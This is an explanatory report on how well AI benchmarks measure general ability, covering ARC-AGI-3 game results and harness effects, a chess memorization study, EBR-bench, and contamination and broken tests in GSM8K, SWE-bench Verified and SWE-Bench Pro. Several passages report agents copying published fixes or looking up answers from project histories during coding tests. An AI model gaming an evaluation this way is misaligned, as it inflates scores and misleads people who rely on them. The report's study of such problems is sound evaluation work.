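The researchers compared their predictor with programs that predict success from the text of the question. On questions from familiar tasks, the predictor separated successes from failures about as well as the best of these programs, and its probabilities were considerably more accurate. On tasks and benchmarks withheld from the predictor, it did substantially better than the best of them, and far better than assuming that a model's average score would carry over. This is probably because "needs level 4 logical reasoning" means the same thing on a new benchmark, while clues in the wording of questions often don't.

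The profiles are also evidence about the deep and contingent explanations. Zhou and colleagues studied 15 models and found that a model's abilities on the knowledge scales depended mostly on its size. Training a model to reason at length raised its abilities in logic, quantities, abstraction and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds. If developers can raise one group of abilities without raising another as much, models have more than one ability. But each group is broad, which doesn't fit the idea that every skill takes separate work.

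The withheld tasks were new to the predictor, but not necessarily to the language models, which may have seen them in training because they came from published benchmarks. Cambridge Judge Business School makes a stronger claim, that the method predicts success on tasks a model "has never encountered before". One scale partly accounts for earlier exposure by rating how unusual each task is, but GPT-4o can only estimate from a question whether similar ones are common. The first version of the scales also covers only written questions, not work in which an agent must explore an environment, act and learn from what happens.

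## Can these systems work out games whose rules they have not been told?

Most of the benchmarks behind the general factor consist of written questions, which a model may answer by recalling something similar from its training text. A newly invented game leaves a player much less to recall than written questions or a well-known game would. The player has to try moves, watch the results, guess at the rules and drop the guess when a move goes wrong. The record of moves then shows how much experience the player needed, which is close to what Chollet meant by intelligence.

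### Familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, measured how much familiarity helps within one game, chess. They showed each model 500 positions of each kind in the table and asked for the strongest move. The last two columns give the share of replies they counted as illegal moves.

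| Positions | How the researchers chose them | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Near-familiar | Arise from ten random legal moves by each side; absent from the database | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Random | Both kings and up to ten other pieces a side, on random squares | 51.6% | 72.0% |

A bishop moves the same way in every position, so a player who had fully learned the rules would have little reason to break them more often in unfamiliar positions. Pleiss and colleagues consider the increase in illegal moves better evidence than the decline in move quality, because random positions may be harder to play well.

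Claude's 72% failure rate on random boards is hard to interpret because it includes replies that the researchers' program could not read as moves. These made up 14.4% of Claude's replies overall. Few can have come from familiar positions, where only 2.2% of its replies failed for any reason, so at least a third of its failures on random boards must have been unreadable replies. Gemini hardly ever gave an unreadable reply, so such replies don't explain the rise in its failure rate from 0.2% on familiar positions to 51.6% on random boards.

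The table shows quick answers, because both models ran at their lowest reasoning setting. When GPT-5 reasoned at moderate length, the average damage its moves did to its position, as judged by a chess engine, fell by 77% in familiar positions and 65% in random ones. The gap between the two shrank from the equivalent of about eight pawns per move to about three, but the ratio of random to familiar damage rose from 16 to 25. Pleiss and colleagues conclude from this ratio that reasoning mainly amplifies memory, though it rose because GPT-5 became very good in familiar positions.

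Under the three grades of novelty, a random chess position is only a new item in a familiar environment. The models also had one try at each position and no feedback. They applied known rules less reliably on strange boards, but the experiment didn't test whether they would learn new rules by playing.

### Learning a game from its screen

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built ARC-AGI-3 to test that kind of learning. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games made by an in-house studio. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. Nothing moves while the player thinks, so quick reflexes don't help.

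Suppose pressing a key moves a small block, which stops at some coloured squares but passes through others. The player might guess that the squares that stop it are walls and that the block has to reach a particular corner. If reaching the corner does nothing, the player has to think of another goal. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

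The designers built the games only from ideas that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist, bounce and can be inside one another. They excluded letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go". They also checked that the games differed. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

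The designers also required that random play succeed no more than once in 10,000 tries, with some leeway for the opening levels. More systematic searching can still succeed. The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition was a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture and then tried a great many of them. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. Counting actions is one way to distinguish this sort of search from understanding.

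Twenty-five of the 135 games are public. The foundation keeps 55 hidden for its competition and another 55 for testing commercial models. It calls this last set "semi-private" because the models run on their developers' computers, so the games could leak. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics.

### Scoring by the number of actions

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game without instructions, for at most 30 minutes. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, and no one had to solve them all. The paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 for the released dataset.

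The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. (If four people did, it is the third-lowest count.) An agent's score for the level is (h/a)², where h is the baseline and a is the agent's number of actions. Credit for beating the baseline is capped. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, they have weights of 1 to 5. Here is an invented example:

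| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% |

The score for the game is the sum of the weighted level scores divided by the sum of the weights:

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 4.03 / 15 = 26.9%

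The agent finished four of the five levels but scored only 27%. A game's score is also capped at the weighted share of levels completed, but the cap here is 10/15, so it does not affect the result. The benchmark score is the average over all games. To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human baseline on a level, since it could then earn at most 4% for that level anyway.

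Forum commenter momom2 objects that this metric guarantees humans a high score and penalizes anything slightly worse. The objection has some merit, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses published records of human play to estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. An agent that scores 50% may therefore be about as good as a typical person, even though its score suggests it is only half as good.

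### Results from March to September 2026

The table shows scores on the 55 semi-private games, in the foundation's own minimal harness.

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 scored between 0.1% and 0.4% at the launch in March. These figures come from the April revision of the paper, which gives a little extra credit for using fewer actions than the human baseline. The March rules gave none, as The Decoder reported. The next models scored about the same, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The July record comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize tested that model only at high reasoning effort because time was short.

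When Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, ARC Prize announced that it had reworded the prompt to invite models to carry notes from one move to the next. It did not retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000, according to its posts as reproduced in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. Part of the rise in scores since March may therefore come from the new prompt.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory.

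As Astra learned each game, it took notes in a shorthand it invented for that game. It recorded where objects were, what each control did and which steps Astra planned next. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrols, and another to check its predictions against the screen.

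Astra also learned from little experience. In the Provider Adapter, at maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games. It now says that once a leading model has understood a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

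However, Astra costs much more than a person. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### How much of the score belongs to the harness?

At the launch, the foundation gave the models no tools and almost no instructions. It wanted to measure the models themselves, and it feared that scores achieved with a cleverly designed harness would mostly reflect the skill of the engineers who built it. An experiment with researchers at Duke University seemed to confirm this. The researchers built a harness while working with three public games, and the foundation then tried it on the rest. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, TR87, but the score stayed at 0% on another, BP35.

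The foundation concluded that such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games, but its own example is mixed. TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with, so the harness evidently helped with one new game and failed on another. The jump to 97.1% also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids well enough to play.

OpenAI objected in July that the official harness discarded too much of its models' earlier work. The harness deleted a model's private reasoning after each move, and it dropped the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol still had access to recent moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again at every turn. OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both on, Sol's score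 on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses the same settings for every company to keep comparisons fair. By September it had decided to publish results from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the 99.9% score to the harness. Its best evidence is that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning off, compared with 62.7% in the Standard harness with reasoning at maximum. The memory features clearly matter more than the reasoning setting. With reasoning off, there is presumably little private reasoning to preserve, so the improvement at that setting probably comes from keeping a better record of the game.

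But the harness can't account for the whole result, because very similar settings brought GPT-5.6 Sol to only 38.3%, on easier games. The Provider Adapter also contains no hints about the games, unlike a harness designed for them. It gives the model a working memory, which users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, already get. The 99.9% is therefore the better guide to how the product performs, and the 62.7% is the figure to compare with Claude Opus 5's 30.16%. Some press coverage, including The Next Web's, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two harnesses and exaggerates the improvement from Sol to Astra.

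Neither harness can show how unfamiliar the games were to Astra. A developer could generate huge numbers of similar games and train on them, and the foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether by accident or on purpose. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used those benchmarks' number-to-colour code, although the prompt had not mentioned it. Outsiders can't rule out similar preparation for ARC-AGI-3. If it took place, the hidden games were more like new items in a familiar environment than new environments.

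### One agent in three environments

An engineer can also improve a harness without adapting it to any particular task. Rodionov tried this in September and October 2026 (*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, 2026). He built a simple agent around Codex and ran it with the same code and prompts in three environments: the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, a set of text-based mazes called AGI Maze, and a set of practical command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench. Each environment supplied its own description of the task. EnvTraverse, the software that connects the agent to the environments, is public.

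Rodionov then changed one instruction. The Baseline agent was told to continue until the task was complete, while the "Stop-and-report" agent was told to continue while it could proceed confidently, and otherwise to stop and report the problem. A script replied to these reports with a reminder of the goal and an instruction to carry on, and no person read them.

This change raised the average ARC-AGI-3 score by 1.37 to 7.29 percentage points, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Two further versions added procedures specific to ARC-AGI-3.

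| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Stop-and-report | With scripted resets | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

The specialised agent sorts its observations by level and attempt, and it has to keep a written account of how the game works. It gets no extra facts about the games, and the general agent could have organised itself in the same way. A simpler case is resetting the level, which a player has to do after losing in order to try again. Every agent's instructions explain this. When Rodionov had a script reset the level instead of the model, the agent closed about 34% to 60% of the gap between Stop-and-report and the specialised agent. The models evidently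 did not reliably use helpful information they already had.

The harness can also strongly affect how broad a model appears. On the same 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings and 89.6% in Rodionov's Baseline agent, which could write code, keep files and view each frame as an image. The comparison is not exact, because Rodionov also explained the conventions for levels and resets and set his own limit on actions. Still, someone who saw only the first score would badly underestimate what the model can do in a general-purpose coding agent.

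Rodionov developed the new instruction while working on ARC-AGI-3, so AGI Maze is a better check on it. On AGI Maze, stop-and-report did better in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.23 points, and 0.20 points worse in the other. On Terminal-Bench, the changes ranged from −1.50 to +2.25 points, with no clear direction.

He also tested whether practice helps. Before some mazes, the agent worked through seven tutorial mazes with a full map, then attempted the target maze with the map hidden. The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's score with both versions of the agent at both reasoning settings, in one case from 66.7% to 58.2%. They raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by a little over two points at extra-high effort. At maximum effort, they raised its score with one version of the agent and lowered it with the other.

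These results warrant caution for several reasons. Each figure is the average of only two or three runs. The better ARC-AGI-3 agents also used more computation. Stop-and-report cost 2% to 52% more than Baseline, and with GPT-5.5 at high effort the specialised agent cost nearly seven times as much. Rodionov did not compare the agents at equal cost, so the gains may come from more computation as well as better procedures. Finally, public games are easier than hidden ones and can be a poor guide to them, as one prize-winner in ARC Prize's competition remarked (ARC Prize, 2026).

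### Practising a longer game

A person solves a typical ARC-AGI-3 game in about eight minutes. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes EBR-bench, a test with a much longer learning period. It uses Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness, and one playthrough of the tested part takes a person two to four hours. The agents get the rulebook, unlike in ARC-AGI-3, but they have to learn to play well by playing repeatedly and taking notes.

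In the first experiments, agents played the game 10 or 30 times and knew that only the last 20% of playthroughs would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an expert reached. Newer models did somewhat better than older ones, but only because they started with higher scores.

The agents' mistakes suggest why practice did not help. In this game, the player's deck of cards is also a health bar. Damage, called fatigue, removes cards, and the day ends when none are left. An expert loses about 0.6 cards to fatigue per round and can play about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round, compared with 3.5 for a player making random moves, and played fewer than eight rounds a day. The agents also tried few of the possible decks, although they had many playthroughs left and a strong deck can score twice as much as a weak one.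 Even detailed advice from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

These results are now out of date. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, reports that since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the leading models' average scores have exceeded the median human's, and the models have occasionally matched the best human. The human scores come from 15 recruits, two of whom dropped out early. The recruits used a text interface much like the agents' interface.

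A high score alone would not show learning, so Epoch also compares a model's better score when it gets only two playthroughs with its better score on the last two of ten. In July, the scores after extra practice were about the same or lower. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. These gains are modest for eight more playthroughs, but they are evidence that some models can now improve at an unfamiliar game by taking notes.

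Some of Astra's initial success came from a single card that lets a player avoid much of the trouble with fatigue and travel. The best human player had found the same trick. Epoch removed the card to measure broader learning and now publishes Astra's score without it. Removing the card makes the benchmark a better test of general play, but the score no longer reflects that Astra worked out how to exploit it, which was itself a discovery about an unfamiliar game.

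Here too, the harness affects the result. Generality Labs, which Epoch paid to audit the benchmark, found that the benchmark's setup for notes and memory probably understated what the models could learn. Changing only how much text a model could accumulate before the software summarised it moved GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5 did better with earlier summaries, while Claude Fable 5 did better with later ones. Epoch kept most of its design because it wants to know how models perform without elaborate help.

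### What games leave untested

The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and completing a level starts the next one, which soon confirms a correct guess about the goal. A bookkeeper reconciling accounts gets no such confirmation, and a mistake may go unnoticed for months. ARC Prize says that the benchmark lacks the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and that Astra's score does not make it an AGI.

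The designers also kept language and specialist knowledge out of the games so that nobody could succeed by remembering facts. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would do work that requires knowledge, such as applying the tax law of an unfamiliar country. Earthborne Rangers involves much more reading and planning, but a player who makes a bad move still loses only points. An agent can experiment in a game in ways that would be reckless with a company's customer records.

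The tests provide even less evidence about whether an agent retains what it learns from one game to the next. An agent stores what it learns during a game only in its notes and conversation, and Rodionov, for example, cleared both before each new game. His maze tutorials came closest to testing whether experience carries over, but the mazes all belonged to one family. It is unknown whether an agent that had worked out twenty different games would learn the twenty-first faster.

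## How can benchmark scores misstate what a system can do on new tasks?

ARC-AGI-3 uses newly invented games, most of which are hidden, but outsiders still cannot tell how familiar the games were to the models. Most benchmarks are much less protected, because their questions, and often the answers, are on public websites that developers copy to build training data. A high score can therefore exaggerate the range of tasks a system can do. Faulty scoring can also make results too high or too low, because a test can accept wrong answers or reject right ones.

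### How answers reach a system

The simplest form of contamination is a test item that appears word for word in the training data. Prathifkumar et al. (2025) cite a check for this in the training data of StarCoder, a code-writing model. Researchers searched for duplicates, had experts confirm them, and found overlap with 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark.

Developers can delete training passages that share a long run of words with a benchmark, but this misses close variants, such as a reworded question with the same numbers and answer. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026), researchers deliberately trained models on 660 questions from an arithmetic test, either in the original wording or paraphrased, and held out the other 659 for comparison.

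It is hard to say how closely a training problem must resemble a test problem before it counts as contamination. Training data includes both practice problems that teach a general skill and near-copies of test problems that mostly teach the answers. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the short programming problems most like their training data and on those least like it. Some of that gap may not come from memorization, since problems with many near-copies online are probably easier on average.

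Agents can also find answers during the test. An agent with web access may find the published fix for the bug it is supposed to repair, or the test's designers may have forgotten to remove a later version of the project that contains the fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied published solutions on 351 of the programming tasks it solved. When the site with those solutions was blocked, the model still solved 237 of the tasks. It could therefore do about two thirds of them without copying, but the other third had raised its score without showing that it could solve them itself.

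### Looking for contamination from outside

Outsiders without access to a model's training data have to infer from its behaviour whether that data included the test questions, and the results of every method for doing this could have another explanation.

| Method | Sign of contamination | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recall probe: ask for details of a test item that the prompt leaves out | The model supplies exact wording, names or code | The prompt gave away more than the tester intended |
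| Fresh parallel test: write new items to match the old ones | A lower score on the new items | The new items are harder |
| Later items: use tasks that appeared after the model's release | A lower score on the later tasks | The later tasks are harder or of a different kind |
| Altered copy: change the names, wording or numbers but keep the task | A lower score on the copy | The alteration makes the task harder |

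A model's failure to recite a test item does not prove that the item was absent from its training data. The model may still have learned something from it, just as students who saw an exam in advance will do better even if they can't repeat the questions.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a statistical method to detect memorisation without requiring the model to recite the text. A model usually predicts a text better after seeing similar examples, but if it has memorised the text, the examples can make its predictions worse. On GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school arithmetic, examples worsened predictions for 21% to 78% of the questions, depending on which of four small models was tested. They never did so on a copy of GSM8K that gave the arithmetic operations new meanings. The paper attributes the difference to memorisation, but the comparison may overstate how much the models had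 memorised, because examples are unusually helpful when familiar operations have new definitions.

### A second arithmetic test

The best-known parallel test is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues built to match GSM8K (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). People wrote the new problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that needed a certain number of steps and wrote another that needed the same number. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. Finally, they removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. They kept 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts.

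Several checks suggest that GSM1k closely matches GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem identified the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both.

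Many newer models scored no lower on GSM1k, a set of new problems written to match the GSM8K maths benchmark, than on GSM8K itself. But the worst lost about 8 percentage points, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families lost some. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K tended to lose more, which suggests memorisation, although this explained only about a third of the variation in how the models ranked by points lost.

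The strongest models of the time, including the leading versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no loss. Their developers might have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models might have been good enough at arithmetic that exposure to the test questions made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a clear loss, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone.

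Contaminated models could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model over 25 times its size.

*Excess Separability* (2026) cautions that a gap between scores on two tests can also come from the tests being imperfectly matched, or from models having adapted to the older test's style. The absence of a gap is also limited evidence. A model that can do any primary-school sum will get the same score whether or not it has seen the questions, so the result for the strongest models tells us little about harder work, where remembering an answer might determine whether a model succeeds.

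Some smaller models still score lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. In *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a family of open chat models did suspiciously well on GSM8K, sometimes beating models specialised for reasoning, but scored 2 to 7 points lower on GSM1k. One of them scored 86.1% on GSM8K, 82.6% on GSM1k, and 75.9% on a version of GSM8K with changed numbers and irrelevant details. GSM1k is also a less reliable check than it was, because Zhang and colleagues promised to publish it by June 2025 at the latest, and newer models may have trained on it.

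### How a SWE-bench task works

This problem is worse for programming benchmarks, because the code, bug reports and fixes are usually all public. SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each began as a bug report or feature request on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A developer then changed the project's code and added tests to confirm that the change worked.

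Each task starts with the project's code as it was just before the change. The agent gets this code and the text of the report, and must write a patch (a set of edits to the code) without seeing the tests. The grading software applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. One group failed on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other passed on the old code and should still pass unless the patch has broken something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

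The project's developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so a different fix that also works can fail them. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. According to the bug report, a date form should not crash when somebody enters an enormous year. The test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0", a value that appears nowhere in the bug report. A patch that returned the user's own input would stop the crash but fail the test.

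OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500, which it called SWE-bench Verified. For the next year and a half, developers routinely reported a score on this set when they announced new models.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

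That percentage covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, though The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* gives it as the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked these tasks because a model had trouble with them, so one would expect more of them to have bad tests. The audit identified about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. It did not examine the other 362, so the true share could be higher.

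In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One task was to make pylint, a program that checks Python code, read a certain kind of annotation, but the tests failed unless the patch contained a function named `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the report. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that wasn't in the report. For example, a developer had fixed three problems in a mathematics library at once, and the task description included only one of them, but the tests covered all three. The audit also found other kinds of flaws.

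Models pass some of the 82 flawed tasks. If they couldn't, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and a score of 80.9% would be close to the ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the task did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added a setting of that name in about version 4.1, so its memory of Django supplied what the description left out. A flawed test can therefore increase the advantage a model gets from contamination, because a model that has memorized the original fix passes where an equally good programmer without that memory would fail.

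OpenAI also tested whether models could recall the benchmark's tasks. It gave GPT-5 the tasks and their solutions, then had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns to elicit the details. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini gave a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID.

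OpenAI published examples of recall but no count of the tasks affected. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often it happens. They revealed each bug report to a model piece by piece while experts checked whether the model mentioned details it had not yet been given. Every model they tested showed signs of exposure on more than 65% of the tasks, including cases in which it only named the right file, which a programmer who knows the project might guess. Every model also recalled part of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18% of the tasks, which is much harder to explain without exposure.

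OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder pointed out that the company may gain from this, because contamination can inflate its rivals' scores, although OpenAI's own model was among those with leaked answers. Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page.

### The replacement had the same faults

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and that the average solution changes 107 lines of code in four files. Engineers rewrote the original reports to add missing requirements. The 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences require anyone who distributes modified versions to share the code on the same terms, which Scale hoped would discourage AI companies from training on them. Another 276 tasks come from the private code of 18 start-ups,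 and Scale keeps the other 858 in reserve.

At the launch, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each solved about 23% of the public tasks. On the private code, GPT-5 solved 14.9% and Claude 17.8%. Scale considers the private results a more realistic measure of how well models generalise. The gap could come from the models' familiarity with the public projects, but the start-ups' code may also be harder, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

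Eight months later, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in July 2026, and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Software flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Coding agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

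The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space between two words while the hidden test required two spaces, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

These figures imply that the best model passed at least 105 broken tasks. Its score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 were not broken. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete patch could pass, and for about 69 tasks this was the fault the engineers named most often. Even if the model passed all 69, it also passed at least 36 whose main defect was something else, such as an overly strict test or a misleading description. It may have guessed, remembered or looked up what the original developers did.

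Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI systems, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because models often looked up the answers, in some cases by copying solutions from the projects' stored histories. The Decoder reports that when the firm switched to another benchmark, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

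### Disguising a familiar project

Evidence that a model remembers a task does not show how much the memory helps. To measure this, Chen and colleagues built SchrodingerRepo, which changes how a software project looks but leaves what it does alone. It works in four steps:

1. One language model rewrites the bug report, and another checks that no requirement has gone missing.
2. The software renames the project's files, folders, functions and other parts. If "Query" becomes "Ledger" and "Set" becomes "Suite", Django's `QuerySet` turns into `LedgerSuite`, and "Query" becomes "Ledger" everywhere else too. A translator converts the agent's commands back to the real names and converts the output to the invented ones.
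3. It changes the order of functions within the files that matter for the fix, wherever the order makes no difference to the program.
4. It rewrites the code around the bug in another form that behaves the same way, bug included.

After the third and fourth steps, Chen and colleagues ran the project's tests to confirm that the bug was still there and nothing else had broken. When the agent finished, they translated its patch back into the original project and graded it with the usual tests. They averaged the results over three disguised versions of each task.

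| Model | Original project | Disguised project | Change in points | Extra actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 | 116% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 | 76% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 | 81% |

To save money, the researchers tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, so its figures are not comparable with the rest.

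Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. On its own it lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the report lowered them by 0 to 2 points. More than 80% of the extra actions were spent searching, reading and trying things out, and few were spent editing code. In one Django task, the agent took 37 actions on the original project and 217 on the disguised one, and produced the same patch both times.

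This design isolates the effect of familiarity better than a parallel test does. The original and disguised versions have the same bug, behaviour and grading tests, so a difference in score cannot come from one set having harder bugs or worse tests. Its weakness is that renaming also removes clues that would help a newcomer. Somebody who had never heard of Django could guess that `QuerySet` involves database queries, but could not guess this from `LedgerSuite`.

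Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on 110 tasks that GPT-5.4-mini could not have seen, because they were newer than the model. The tasks came from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent GitHub issues. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without it. If the disguise simply made programming harder, success should have dropped here as well.

The result supports their explanation but does not prove it. On the new tasks, the agent took 8% more actions and read 22% more text when the project was disguised, so the disguise creates some extra work even without leaked answers. The increases were far larger on SWE-bench Verified, where the same model took 76% more actions and read more than three times as much text. But with only 19 successes in the sample, a true loss of two or three could easily go undetected. A new task can also belong to an old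 and famous project, and the disguise added more work in projects of that kind. The experiment therefore cannot fully separate memory of a particular fix from general knowledge of the code around it. That general knowledge is a legitimate skill, though it helps less with a company's private software.

None of the four models was a 2026 flagship. The GSM1k results suggest that stronger models might lose less, and DeepSeek, which explored the most, lost the fewest points in this experiment. But larger models also tend to memorise more of their training data. Even these four models kept 75% to 92% of their original success rate in the disguised projects, so familiarity explains only a minority of their performance.

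*Saving SWE-Bench* (2025) rewrites formal bug reports as the kind of request that programmers type to a chat assistant, arguing that scores on the formal reports overstate what agents can do in practice. A lower score on the rewritten requests would reflect their vagueness as well as any loss of familiar wording.

### Correct work that fails the test

Memory and copying raise scores, but hidden requirements lower them. *Relic* (2026) says that "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". If the instructions ask a program to read every valid file in a certain format, it is fair to test the program on an unfamiliar file in that format, but not on a file in a format that the instructions never mentioned.

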